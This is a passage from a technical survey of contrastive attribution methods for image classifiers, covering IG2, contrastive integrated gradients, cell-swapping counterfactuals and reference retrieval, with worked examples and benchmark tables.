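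Zhuo and Ge also tried using the plain difference between the input and GradCF as an explanation. On wafer maps (images showing the defective chips on a silicon wafer), this difference highlighted the failed regions but also a lot of noise. Multiplying the difference by the score's gradient removed much of the noise.

The curved path is also meant to reduce noise. Along a straight line, the score often stays nearly constant for long stretches, where the gradients have little to do with the direction of travel and their small contributions accumulate as noise, a problem known as saturation. GradPath moves in a direction that changes the representation quickly, so the score tends to fall early. Zhuo and Ge averaged the score along the path for 100 examples each from ImageNet, a set of handwritten digits and a set of questions sorted by type. GradPath left the flat stretch sooner than both a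 straight line and the path of Guided IG, an earlier method that changes the pixels with the smallest gradients first but keeps every pixel between its baseline value and its input value.

### An example with two features

Zhuo and Ge illustrate the difference with the function $F = \max(x_1,\, x_2 - 1)$. The input is (3, 3), which scores 3, and the reference is (0, 0), which scores 0.

On the straight line between the reference and the input, the two features are always equal, so $x_1$ is always larger than $x_2 - 1$ and alone determines the score. Integrated gradients therefore gives $x_1$ an attribution of 3 and $x_2$ an attribution of 0. Zhuo and Ge find this counterintuitive. If $x_1$ fell to 0, $x_2$ alone would keep the score at 2.

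For GradPath, we use the function's output as the representation. At (3, 3) only $x_1$ affects the output, so the path lowers $x_1$ from 3 to 2, where it equals $x_2 - 1$. Each later step lowers whichever of $x_1$ and $x_2 - 1$ is larger, so the two features fall alternately until the output reaches 0 at about (0, 1), which is GradCF. Both features get credit because both helped lower the output.

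In this example, the improvement comes entirely from the path, although Zhuo and Ge attribute part of it to the more reasonable baseline. On a straight line from (0, 1) to (3, 3), $x_1$ is larger than $x_2 - 1$ the whole way, so $x_2$ would again receive no attribution.

### Only the reference's representation counts

IG2 uses the reference image only through its representation, $h(r)$. Two references with the same representation therefore produce the same path, GradCF and attribution map, however different they look. With a straight-line path from each reference, the maps would differ because the pixel differences between the input and the reference would differ.

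Suppose the representation and the score are both $x_1 + x_2$, and the input is (3, 4). The references (0, 3) and (3, 0) both have the representation 3. Since both features affect the representation equally, GradPath lowers them equally and ends at (1, 2) with either reference.

| Reference | Attributions, straight line | Attributions, IG2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) | 3 and 1 | 2 and 2 |
| (3, 0) | 0 and 4 | 2 and 2 |

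This property is useful when the representation leaves out something the user doesn't care about. If a network averages over positions before its last layer, a Rottweiler on the left of the frame and one on the right have similar representations, so they should give similar maps when used as references. In Zhuo and Ge's test with shifted 1s and a set of 7s as references, the IG2 maps moved with the 1, while the straight-line maps did not. The property also fits their observation that IG2 depends more on the reference's class than on the particular image. If the representations of each class cluster tightly around one point, all the images of a class are nearly interchangeable as references.

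But it also means that the reference photograph is a poor guide to the map. Someone shown a Doberman, a Rottweiler and an IG2 map will probably look for visible differences between the two dogs, although the method never compared them. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) made a network represent one image much like a different natural image, using changes too small for people to notice. With such an altered image as the reference, IG2 would give nearly the same map as with the image whose representation it imitates.

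IG2 also has a theoretical drawback. Ordinary integrated gradients gives two networks the same attributions if they have the same outputs for every input and use the same baseline. IG2 does so only if their representations match too, and Zhuo and Ge extend the usual definition to include this condition. Two networks with identical outputs could therefore receive different IG2 maps because they represent inputs differently in their last hidden layer.

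### What the attributions add up to

Zhuo and Ge point out that IG2 satisfies completeness, like every method that integrates gradients along a path. Its attributions sum to $F(x) - F(\text{GradCF})$, which need not equal the difference in score between the input and the reference photograph. If the Doberman logit is 8 for the input, 2 for the reference and 3.5 for GradCF, the attributions should add up to 4.5, not 6.

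The two differences agree if GradCF reaches the reference's representation exactly, because the scores depend only on the representation. Otherwise, the limit from the previous section applies. When the representation comes from the last layer before the scores, the logits of GradCF and the reference can differ by at most $\lVert w\rVert$ times the remaining distance between their representations. A user who wants to explain the contrast with the reference should check this distance.

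Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) make the same point in *FRInGe* about their method, which alters the input until the model's predicted class probabilities are nearly equal. Completeness holds for the image the method actually reaches, and only up to numerical error. They warn that this error can become severe if the path changes direction abruptly between steps.

The example with two features is such a case. Once $x_1$ and $x_2 - 1$ are tied, the path zigzags. Each step starts with a gradient of 1 for the feature it lowers, but partway through, the other feature's term becomes the larger one and the score stops falling. The formula still applies the starting gradient to the whole step. With small steps, it gives $x_1$ about 3 and $x_2$ about 2, a total of 5, although the score fell by only 3. Smaller steps don't help, because there are then more of them. Averaging the gradients at the two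 ends of each step, as Martino and Tschiatschek do, gives about 2 and 1, which add up to the actual fall.

Image networks contain many sharp bends of this kind, because their most common building block replaces negative numbers with zero. The error this causes in IG2 varies between networks, but it is easy to check by comparing the sum of the attributions with $F(x) - F(\text{GradCF})$.

### Results on photographs

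Zhuo and Ge tested IG2 on ImageNet photographs with the Inception-v3 network. They measured mask overlap in two ways. The mask AUC is the probability that a random pixel inside the human-drawn outline has a higher attribution than a random pixel outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The mask sum rises as more of the attribution falls inside the outline. They also computed versions of the insertion and deletion scores.

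| Method | Mask AUC | Mask sum | Insertion | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.536 | 0.327 | 0.476 | 0.205 |
| Guided IG, black baseline | 0.599 | 0.464 | 0.545 | 0.212 |
| Expected gradients | 0.666 | 0.431 | 0.557 | 0.116 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.747 | 0.498 | 0.561 | 0.274 |
| IG2 | 0.805 | 0.516 | 0.656 | 0.115 |

KernelSHAP is a version of SHAP that blacks out blocks of pixels and measures how the score changes. The most informative comparison is between IG2 and expected gradients, because both drew real images from the same source and averaged over several of them. Expected gradients uses these images as baselines and follows straight lines from them to the input, whereas IG2 uses only their representations. IG2 scored much higher on mask AUC and insertion, so the choice of images can't explain its advantage. The two scored about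 the same on deletion. Zhuo and Ge suggest that even an incomplete map can mark enough of an object that removing the marked pixels changes the prediction.

IG2's lead was smaller on the questions, where its insertion score was 0.942, against 0.940 for expected gradients. On wafer maps, DeepSHAP did better than IG2 on mask AUC (0.863 against 0.849) and on deletion.

### Separating the baseline from the path

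IG2 changes both the baseline and the path, so Zhuo and Ge tried different combinations of the two on wafer maps.

| Path | Baseline | Mask AUC | Mask sum | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Black | 0.732 | 0.342 | 0.829 | 0.061 |
| Straight line | Real wafer maps | 0.810 | 0.445 | 0.777 | 0.053 |
| Straight line | GradCF | 0.845 | 0.510 | 0.842 | 0.041 |
| Guided IG | Black | 0.758 | 0.450 | 0.789 | 0.050 |
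| Guided IG | Real wafer maps | 0.804 | 0.493 | 0.775 | 0.043 |
| Guided IG | GradCF | 0.781 | 0.472 | 0.819 | 0.037 |
| GradPath | GradCF | 0.849 | 0.551 | 0.898 | 0.036 |

With a straight-line path, replacing real wafer maps with GradCF as the baseline improved all four scores. Replacing the straight line with GradPath then barely changed the mask AUC but raised insertion from 0.842 to 0.898. The baseline seems to mainly improve overlap with the outline, and the path seems to mainly improve insertion. With the Guided IG path, however, GradCF had lower mask overlap than real wafer maps on both measures, so it isn't the best baseline for every path.

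The results for the black baseline are identical to those in Zhuo and Ge's main comparison, but the results for real wafer maps are not. There, expected gradients, which also uses straight lines from real images, scored 0.850 on mask AUC and 0.883 on insertion, better than a straight line from GradCF. The difference may come from averaging over more wafer maps or from drawing them only from wafers without a failure pattern. Either way, GradCF's advantage over real images depends on how one uses them.

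### Layers, distances and step sizes

The choice of layer had little effect on IG2 in the one test that Zhuo and Ge report. They built GradPath from different layers of their wafer-map classifier and compared the resulting maps by eye. Using deeper layers made the plain difference between the input and GradCF less noisy but changed the IG2 maps only slightly, presumably because the score's gradient filters out much of the noise whichever layer is used. The classifier has three convolutional and two fully connected layers. Early and late layers differ far more in a network with dozens of layers, so the result may not carry over.

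The choice of distance mattered more. The table shows how the ImageNet scores changed when Zhuo and Ge replaced Euclidean distance in the objective.

| Distance | Mask AUC | Mask sum | Insertion | Deletion (a rise is worse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | −0.055 | −0.021 | +0.018 | +0.047 |
| L1 | −0.065 | −0.027 | −0.028 | +0.003 |

On wafer maps, L1 distance was worse than Euclidean distance on all four scores, and cosine distance was worse by a smaller margin. On the questions, cosine distance slightly improved insertion but slightly worsened deletion. Zhuo and Ge conclude that Euclidean distance is not significantly better than cosine distance but that L1 distance is a poor choice.

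The distance formulas may explain why. With Euclidean distance, each feature of the representation affects the image update in proportion to its remaining difference from the reference, so the largest differences dominate. With L1 distance, every feature has equal weight in the update, even if it is already almost right, and its effect reverses when it overshoots, which would add noise to the path. Cosine distance doesn't depend on the length of the representation, so GradCF's representation can point in the right direction and still produce different class scores from the reference.

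These tests concern the distance used to build the path from a given reference. They don't show which distance is best for picking a reference from a collection, because Zhuo and Ge drew their ImageNet references at random.

Small steps change only the most important pixels, so the map has little noise but may miss parts of the object. Large steps cover more of the object but add noise. The number of steps matters little once the distance has stopped falling. Zhuo and Ge chose a different step size for each dataset, from 0.01 for the questions to 1,024 for ImageNet, partly because the inputs have different ranges.

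They also tried moving only the pixels with the largest gradients at each step. On wafer maps this removed noise, but when they let very few pixels move, the attributions on some relevant regions almost vanished too.

### Later tests by other researchers

Two groups have since compared IG2 with their own methods, and they disagree about whether it beats ordinary integrated gradients.

Martino and Tschiatschek tested IG2 on about 1,000 ImageNet images and six networks. IG2 produced the most concentrated maps on all six, but its insertion score was always lower than ordinary integrated gradients' (0.596 against 0.647 on Inception-v3), and its deletion score was no better on five of the six. Measures that account for the size of the attributions gave mixed results. On all six networks, IG2's maps predicted more accurately how the logit would respond to small random changes in the image. They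 also did better on a version of the deletion score that measures how well the sizes of the attributions match the changes in the model's confidence, but on the corresponding insertion score they did worse than ordinary integrated gradients on four of the six.

In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested IG2 with random references on three datasets. They subtracted the deletion score from the insertion score, so a higher result is better.

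| Dataset | Network | Integrated gradients | IG2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 0.159 | 0.182 |
| ImageNet | VGG16 | 0.240 | 0.305 |
| ImageNet | Inception-v3 | 0.192 | 0.257 |
| Oxford 102 Flower | ResNet-18 | 0.177 | 0.019 |
| Oxford 102 Flower | VGG16 | 0.318 | 0.219 |
| Oxford 102 Flower | Inception-v3 | 0.255 | 0.082 |

IG2 also beat integrated gradients on photographs of cats and dogs, but it did far worse on the flowers. With ResNet-18, the model's confidence was hardly higher after adding the highest-scored pixels than after deleting them.

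The two groups therefore reached opposite results for insertion with the same network, Inception-v3, on the same kind of photograph. Martino and Tschiatschek started from blurred images and rescaled the confidence curves, and the groups may have run IG2 with different settings. Picard and colleagues proved that changing the fill alone can alter which method scores best, so neither result settles the question. The collapse on flowers is harder to attribute to the test, because Kim and colleagues used the same scores on all three datasets. One possible cause is an unsuitable step size. They used 200 steps for most methods, apparently including IG2, whereas Zhuo and Ge had used 500 or more and tuned the step size to the data. Geiger and colleagues also found poor mask overlap for IG2 on three sets of medical images.

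### Is GradCF an adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an image with small, calculated changes that cause a network to misclassify it. Sabour and colleagues produced theirs with almost the same objective as IG2. As *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) sets it out, their problem is

$$\min_{z}\ \lVert h(z) - h(r)\rVert_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert z - x\rVert_\infty < \varepsilon$$

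The only addition is the limit $\varepsilon$ on how much any pixel may change. This raises an objection to IG2. If invisible changes can give an image of a Doberman the representation of a Rottweiler, GradCF may be the Doberman image with meaningless noise added, and the attribution map may show where that noise is.

An altered image can match the reference's representation and still be adversarial. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), Sabour and colleagues converted the representations of their altered images back into pictures, and the pictures resembled the target images. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) compared adversarial images with real ones in a network's last convolutional layer. The great majority of the adversarial images lay close to real images of the class the network mistook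 them for, and many lay far from their true class.

Zhuo and Ge reply that GradCF is not an adversarial example, because an attack keeps the altered image close to the original so that people won't notice the change, and IG2 has no such limit. They also argue that GradCF stays close to real images of the counter-class, unlike the output of an ordinary attack.

The first half of this reply is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection. Removing the limit allows large, meaningful changes but doesn't require them. The search begins at the input and follows the steepest direction, just as an attack does, so it may reach the reference's representation through fine-grained changes that don't look like anything recognizable. As evidence of realism, Zhuo and Ge rely mainly on pictures in which the difference between the input and GradCF falls on the right parts of digits, wafers and dogs. These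 pictures show where the changes are, but they don't establish that the altered dog looks like a gorilla, or like any real animal.

Martino and Tschiatschek's experiments give some indirect evidence. One of their variants moves the image by plain gradient steps, much as IG2 does, but toward equal class probabilities instead of a reference's representation. In an example with ResNet-18, the prediction changed substantially while the picture still looked like the original, and the attribution map was speckled. The full method adds penalties on fine-grained changes, and it did much better:

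| Insertion score | Inception-v3 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient steps | 0.580 | 0.358 |
| Different step geometry, no smoothing | 0.557 | 0.347 |
| Different step geometry, with smoothing | 0.709 | 0.492 |
| IG2 | 0.596 | 0.369 |

The gain came with the smoothing, and IG2 scored about the same as the versions without it. This suggests that speckled, adversarial-looking changes lower IG2's score on this measure, and that smoothing might help it too. But the test may exaggerate the benefit because it starts from a blurred image, which could favour smooth maps.

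Even if GradCF is adversarial, its attributions still correctly describe how the network's score falls as the input's representation approaches the reference's. But the map is usually read as showing the features that distinguish a Doberman from a Rottweiler, and that reading becomes less reliable because the network may be sensitive to pixels that have nothing to do with the visible differences between the breeds.

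### Integrating a distance between class scores

*Contrastive Integrated Gradients* also uses a squared distance to the reference, but for a different purpose. In IG2, the distance determines the path, and the score supplies the gradients. In contrastive integrated gradients (CIG), the path is a straight line from the reference, and the distance replaces the score. With $\ell$ for the list of logits and $\gamma(\alpha)$ for the point on the line, the attribution of feature $i$ is

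$$\mathrm{CIG}_i = (x_i - r_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial\, \lVert \ell(\gamma(\alpha)) - \ell(r)\rVert_2^2}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The attributions add up to $\lVert \ell(x) - \ell(r)\rVert_2^2$. In the earlier example, the input had logits of 8 for Doberman and 3 for Rottweiler, and the reference had 2 and 9. The differences are 6 and −6, so the attributions add up to 36 + 36 = 72. The total would still be 72 if the input and the reference were swapped, because squaring removes the sign of each difference.

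For a linear model, CIG multiplies each class's ordinary integrated gradients by the difference in that class's logit between input and reference, then adds the results. In the example, this gives 6 times the attribution for the Doberman logit minus 6 times the attribution for the Rottweiler logit. This equals 6 times the integrated gradients of the difference between the two logits, so both methods rank the features in the same order. In a deep network the two rankings can differ, because CIG gives little weight to gradients near the reference, where the logits have hardly changed, and more weight to gradients farther along the path.

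The experiments used scans of tissue slides, which are too large for a network to process whole. A pretrained network turned each small patch of a slide into a list of features, and a classifier combined the patches into a prediction for the slide. The path therefore ran through patch features rather than pixels. Each patch's score was the average size of its features' attributions. The baselines were random patches from 30 slides of another class.

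To evaluate a map, the researchers started with patches from another class and replaced them with the slide's own patches, highest-scored first. The table shows how reliably each classifier, CLAM or MLP, predicted the slide's true class during this process, where 1 is best. The integrated decision gradients method concentrates on the part of the path where the score changes most.

| Tissue | Classifier | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients | Integrated decision gradients | CIG |
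|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph node, breast cancer | CLAM | 0.893 | 0.891 | 0.737 | 0.950 |
| Lymph node, breast cancer | MLP | 0.961 | 0.962 | 0.850 | 0.965 |
| Lung, adenocarcinoma | CLAM | 0.165 | 0.162 | 0.261 | 0.312 |
| Lung, adenocarcinoma | MLP | 0.140 | 0.139 | 0.302 | 0.281 |
| Lung, squamous cell | CLAM | 0.396 | 0.396 | 0.424 | 0.603 |
| Lung, squamous cell | MLP | 0.676 | 0.672 | 0.644 | 0.759 |

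CIG did best in every row except lung adenocarcinoma with the MLP classifier. It also did best on all three types of kidney cancer, though for two of them its score was only about 0.2, compared with 0.09 for a random ordering of patches. Results varied widely between slides. For lymph nodes with CLAM, the standard deviation was 0.26 for integrated gradients and 0.17 for CIG, both much larger than the 0.06 difference between their averages.

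All the methods based on integrated gradients used the same baseline for each slide, so CIG's advantage can't come from a better choice of reference. The plain gradient used no baseline, and it scored almost exactly the same as integrated gradients with patches from another class. On these slides, a reference from another class made a difference only when the function being integrated also measured the contrast with that reference.

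## Replacing parts of the input with parts of reference images

Another way to use a reference image is to copy regions from it into the input until the model's prediction changes. The copied regions are the explanation. DisCERN and NICE do this for tabular data, copying column values instead of image regions. In photographs, the same position can show a wing in one image and sky in another, so the program must also choose which region of the reference to copy and where to put it.

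### Swapping cells of a feature grid

Goyal and colleagues make the swap inside the network rather than in the pixels. The middle layers of an image network output a grid of cells, each holding a list of numbers about one area of the image. For photographs of birds, the network VGG-16 produces a 7 × 7 grid with 512 numbers per cell. The later layers turn any grid into class probabilities, including one that mixes cells from the input and the reference image.

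Let $U$ be the input's grid and $V$ the reference's, each written as a matrix with one row per cell. The mixed grid is

$$M = (1-a)\circ U + a\circ \Pi V$$

The gating vector $a$ has one entry for each input cell: 1 if the program replaces the cell and 0 if it keeps it. The permutation matrix $\Pi$ reorders the reference's cells so that each lines up with the input cell it may replace. The symbol $\circ$ means that each entry of $a$ multiplies a whole row. In a 2 × 2 grid, for example, copying the reference's third cell over the input's second requires $a = (0, 1, 0, 0)$ and a 1 in row 2, column 3 of $\Pi$.

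Copying every cell would always change the prediction but explain nothing. Goyal and colleagues therefore look for the fewest copies that work, which they call the minimum-edit problem:

$$\min_{\Pi,\,a}\ \sum_i a_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(M) = c'$$

Here $f(M)$ is the class that the later layers predict from the mixed grid, and $c'$ is the counter-class. With $n$ cells per grid, there are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ cells of the input and $n!/(n-k)!$ ways to fill them from the reference. The product grows very quickly:

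| Cells copied | 2 × 2 grid | 7 × 7 grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 2,401 |
| 2 | 72 | 2.8 million |
| 3 | 96 | 2 billion |
| 4 | 24 | 1.1 trillion |

Since trying every combination is impractical, Goyal and colleagues copy one cell at a time. The program tries all 2,401 pairs, keeps the one that most increases the log-probability of the counter-class, and repeats the search with the remaining cells until the prediction changes. Five edits take at most about 12,000 runs of the later layers. The result may not be the smallest possible set of edits, because the search can miss two cells that would change the class together but have little effect separately.

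They also offer a version that replaces the search with gradient descent. The entries of $a$ become non-negative weights that add up to one, as do the entries in each row of $\Pi$, so the program can copy a fraction of a cell or blend several cells. A penalty on spread-out weights pushes the result back toward a single pair. On bird photographs, this version found the same solution as the exhaustive search in 80 per cent of cases, and its counter-class probability was on average 92 per cent of the best available.

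### What the copied cells show

Goyal and colleagues tested the search on artificial images in which a single cell contains a circle, square or triangle, and it found the right cell every time. Handwritten digits took 2.67 edits on average. They also tested the search on CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. The reference was either a random image from the counter-class or one with the bird in a similar pose. The bird photographs took 7.4 edits when the counter-class was chosen at random and 5.3 when it was the species with the most similar listed attributes.

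In both photographs, 97 per cent of the selected cells lay on the bird. But the two cells in a pair showed the same body part only 20 per cent of the time. The choice of cell in the input was fairly stable. The first edit fell on the same cell 78 per cent of the time across references of one class, compared with 42 per cent across references of different classes.

A grid cell can carry information from well outside the box drawn around it. According to Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, each cell of VGG-16's grid can respond to an area 212 pixels wide in a photograph 224 pixels wide. Pixels near the centre of that area usually have the most influence, but a cell that seems to hold a beak may also carry information about the rest of the bird. The number of edits also depends on where the researcher splits the network. For another network, ResNet-50, Vandenhende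 and colleagues reduced the number from 8.0 to 3.2 by taking the grid from a slightly earlier layer.

### Why a badly matched reference causes odd edits

Suppose the later layers simply average the cells and apply linear weights. Let $w$ be the counter-class's weights minus those of the input's class. Copying the reference's cell $v_j$ over the input's cell $u_i$ then changes the gap between the two logits by

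$$\frac{w\cdot(v_j-u_i)}{n}$$

The best single edit replaces the input cell with the lowest $w\cdot u_i$ by the reference cell with the highest $w\cdot v_j$. The formula does not require the two cells to show the same part.

The table gives made-up values of $w\cdot u_i$ and $w\cdot v_j$ for four cells. A positive total means that the network predicts the counter-class.

| Input | Reference with visible wing | Reference with hidden wing |
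|---|---|---|
| Wing, −7 | Wing, 9 | Back, 1 |
| Head, −3 | Head, 3 | Head, 3 |
| Tail, −1 | Legs, 2 | Legs, 2 |
| Background, 0 | Background, 0 | Background, 0 |
| Total, −11 | Total, 14 | Total, 6 |

With the first reference, the program copies the reference's wing over the input's wing, which raises the total to 5 and changes the prediction. With the second, the most useful cell left is the head. The program copies it over the input's wing, which raises the total only to −1, and then copies the legs over the input's head, which raises it to 4. Both references belong to the counter-class, but the second needs two edits instead of one, and neither of those two edits makes sense as a comparison of two birds.

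Real examples are similar. In one of Goyal and colleagues' failure cases, the method replaces the input bird's head with the reference bird's long legs. Vandenhende and colleagues show the method replacing a wing with a head.

### Matching parts across many references

Vandenhende and colleagues add a term that favours swaps between similar parts. A separate network gives every cell a second list of numbers, $q_i$ for the input's cells and $p_j$ for the reference's. The estimated probability that cell $i$ matches cell $j$ is

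$$L_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i\cdot p_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(q_i\cdot p_k/\tau)}$$

The program then picks the pair that maximises the log-probability of the counter-class plus $\lambda \log L_{ij}$. Vandenhende and colleagues use $\tau = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$. Suppose an input's wing cell has a dot product of 0.9 with the reference's wing and 0.6 with its head. The term $\lambda \log L_{ij}$ is then 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.6) / 0.1 = 1.2 lower for the head than for the wing, so the program chooses the head only if it makes the counter-class more than $e^{1.2} \approx 3.3$ times as probable as the wing does.

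The separate network learned from unlabelled images. The bird classifier's own features work badly because they distinguish between kinds of beak, while the matching term requires features that are similar for all beaks. With one reference per input, the two cells showed the same part 10.1 per cent of the time when the term used the classifier's features and 22.0 per cent when it used the separate network's. A detector trained on labelled body parts did only slightly better, at 22.2 per cent.

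Their other change is to search many references of the counter-class at once. If one bird's wing is out of view, the program can take a wing from another photograph. Unlike averaging attributions over references, this uses only the most helpful cells. But twenty references would increase the number of pairs for each edit from 2,401 to 48,020. The matching term takes little compute, so the program first uses it to rank all the pairs and then runs the later layers only on the top 10 per cent.

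The table shows what each change contributed for VGG-16 on CUB. "Any part" is how often the swapped cells contain a labelled body part, and "same part" is how often both cells contain the same one.

| Version | Any part (%) | Same part (%) | Edits | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues, one reference | 54.6 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 0.81 |
| With matching term | 52.1 | 22.0 | 6.8 | 1.02 |
| With many references | 65.6 | 13.8 | 3.5 | 9.98 |
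| With both | 69.2 | 36.0 | 3.8 | 10.82 |
| With both and pre-selection | 68.5 | 35.3 | 3.9 | 1.15 |

With a single reference, the matching term made the swaps more sensible but increased the number of edits, because it ruled out some of the most effective cells. The reduction in edits came from using more references. Vandenhende and colleagues describe their method as about ten times faster than the original method, but this is true only if the original also searches many references. The original method with one reference is still the fastest.

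The results on dogs were less favourable. With VGG-16, the share of swaps between matching parts rose from 3.7 to 16.4 per cent, but the number of edits also rose slightly, from 6.3 to 6.6. Even on birds, only about a third of the swaps counted as matching. Vandenhende and colleagues say this understates the true share, because a wing can extend over two cells while its label is in only one.

Both groups tested whether the explanations help people learn to tell bird species apart. In Goyal and colleagues' study of 26 graduate students, average test accuracy was 71 per cent without explanations, 74 per cent with ordinary attribution maps and 79 per cent with swapped regions. The difference between the two kinds of explanation could easily be due to chance. Vandenhende and colleagues hired 25 online workers and used one reference per input for every method. Accuracy was 80.5 per cent with their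 explanations and 76.7 per cent with Goyal and colleagues'. The gap was larger, 82.1 per cent against 64.3, on image pairs chosen because the new method matched parts much better there, but those pairs aren't typical.

### Restricting the search to the object

A matching term can still pair one patch of sky with another. Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, exclude such pairs by limiting the search to the object. Their method has four steps:

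1. A segmentation model outlines the object in the input and in each of 20 references.
2. An attribution method scores the input's cells, and the program sets the scores outside the object to zero.
3. The program ranks the remaining cells and keeps the highest-scored ones, up to half of the total weight.
4. It compares these with the object cells in the references, keeps the most similar 20 per cent of pairs, and tests those on the later layers.

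If a bird covers 20 of the 49 cells in each photograph, the outlines alone reduce the pairs per reference from 2,401 to 400. The attribution map guides the search here, much as it sets the order of copying in DisCERN.

| Method (ResNet-50, CUB) | Any part (%) | Same part (%) | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | 50.9 | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| Dervakos and colleagues | 55.6 | 15.9 | 3.4 |
| Vandenhende and colleagues | 60.3 | 30.2 | 3.2 |
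| Zhang and colleagues | 61.9 | 29.1 | 3.0 |

The gain over Vandenhende and colleagues is small, and the share of matching parts is slightly lower. The test also favours the new method, because the segmentation model received the labelled body parts as hints about where the object was, and the first two measures count those same labels. Restricting the search also means the method never swaps the background, so it can't reveal when a network recognises a seabird partly by the water behind it.

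*Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025), by the same researchers, adapts the idea to images that the model gets wrong. The method estimates each cell's contribution by dimming the grid around it and measuring how far the prediction falls. It then replaces the cell that contributed most with a similar cell that favours the correct class, taken from a set of 20 correctly classified images. It repeats this until the model gives the right answer, for up to 100 attempts.

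### Retrieving a better reference

The second row of the table refers to a method for choosing the reference. In *Choose your Data Wisely*, Dervakos, Thomas and colleagues (2023) describe each image by the concepts it contains, such as a striped wing or a yellow belly. They retrieve the counter-class image whose description requires the smallest total change from the input's. They measure the change from one concept to another by the number of steps between them in a hierarchy. "Cat" and "dog" are 2 steps apart because both are mammals, while "cat" and "ant" are 4 steps apart.

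Zhang and colleagues' method copies no regions, so they presumably used it to pick references for a swapping procedure like that of Goyal and colleagues. If so, better references alone more than doubled the share of matching parts. They barely reduced the number of edits with ResNet-50, but with VGG-16 they reduced it from 5.5 to 4.0, almost as low as the 3.9 for Vandenhende and colleagues' method.

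Dervakos and colleagues also showed 33 people an input image of a bird and two retrieved images, one from their own method and one from that of Vandenhende and colleagues. They asked which retrieved bird was closer in meaning to the input, ignoring pose and background. For ResNet-50, people chose the image from Dervakos and colleagues' method 35 per cent of the time and the other image 15 per cent of the time, and couldn't tell in the remaining half of the cases. For VGG-16, they chose the two images 24 and 14 per cent of the time, respectively.

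*Structure Your Data* (Dimitriou, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2024) adds the relations between concepts to the descriptions, so that a man wearing a helmet differs from a man beside one. A trained network turns each description into a vector, and the method retrieves the counter-class image whose vector has the smallest cosine distance from the input's. On CUB, turning the input's description into the retrieved image's took 10.5 changes on average, compared with 11.73 for Dervakos and colleagues and 13.13 for Vandenhende and colleagues. These are changes to a description, so they aren't comparable with the numbers of copied cells above. Counting changes also suits this method, because its network was trained to approximate that count. People preferred its images to those of Vandenhende and colleagues by 48 to 26 per cent.

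Both retrieval methods match birds on attributes that people have labelled. Like a search with a separate encoder, they use the classifier only to determine each image's class.

### Checking an attribution by copying pixels

Copying can also test an attribution map. In *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021) compute a map from a pair of images, then copy the highlighted pixels from one to the other. Their reference is a generated counterfactual rather than a stored photograph. For each pair of classes, they train a cycle-GAN, which translates images of one class into the other and back. They keep a translated image only if the classifier gives the target class a probability of at least 0.8.

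They then adapt several attribution methods to use the pair. Their integrated gradients path runs from the input to the generated image, and the attributions add up to the rise in the counter-class's probability. Reversing the path would only reverse the signs. The adapted GradCAM works on a late layer's grid. It uses the gradient of the class score to weight the difference between the two images' activations, where ordinary GradCAM weights the input's activations alone.

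To check a map, the program selects the pixels above a threshold and copies them from the input into the generated image. It smooths the edges of the copied area to reduce artefacts. If the map has found what distinguishes the classes, the resulting hybrid should return to the input's class. The measure is

$$\Delta = F_c(x_{\text{hybrid}}) - F_c(\tilde{x})$$

where $F_c$ is the probability of the input's class and $\tilde{x}$ is the generated image. For display, the program chooses the threshold with the best balance between a large $\Delta$ and a small area. Copying 5 per cent of the image for a rise of 0.85 would beat copying 30 per cent for a rise of 0.95, because 0.85 − 0.05 is more than 0.95 − 0.30. Averaging $\Delta$ over all area sizes gives the DAC score, which is best at 1. It is essentially an insertion score that starts from the generated counterfactual instead of a blurred or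 blank image.

| Images | Integrated gradients, ordinary | Integrated gradients, paired | GradCAM, ordinary | GradCAM, paired | Plain difference | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Fruit-fly synapses | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Odd or even number of triangles | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Which of three shapes is missing | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.48 |

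The paired versions did better on every set of images. However, the hybrids are built from the same generated image that the paired methods use as their reference, which gives those methods an advantage. Simply taking the difference between the input and the generated image, without using gradients, did as well as paired integrated gradients on three of the four sets. On those three, most of the benefit seems to come from having a closely matched image. The fourth set contains microscope images of synapses, from which a network can identify the chemical that a synapse releases but human experts can't. On this set, the classifier's gradients helped to pick out the relevant differences.

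The check requires the two images to be aligned. If the reference is a stored photograph of a Rottweiler facing the other way, copying the Doberman's muzzle into it might put the muzzle on the Rottweiler's shoulder. Partly for this reason, Eckstein and colleagues translate the input into the other class with a cycle-GAN instead of using a real reference. But 1,000 classes would require 499,500 cycle-GANs, one for each pair, and the method leaves out every input whose translation fails.

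### When the hybrid looks like nothing in the training data

A change in the class score shows that the network responds differently to the hybrid, but not that the copied feature caused the change in the way a person would assume. The network may be reacting to a visible edge, mismatched lighting or a combination of parts that was absent from its training data. Smoothing the edge removes only the most obvious of these. A useful control would be to copy an area of the same shape from another image in the same class as the receiving image. If the score changed just as much, we could not attribute the change to the copied feature.

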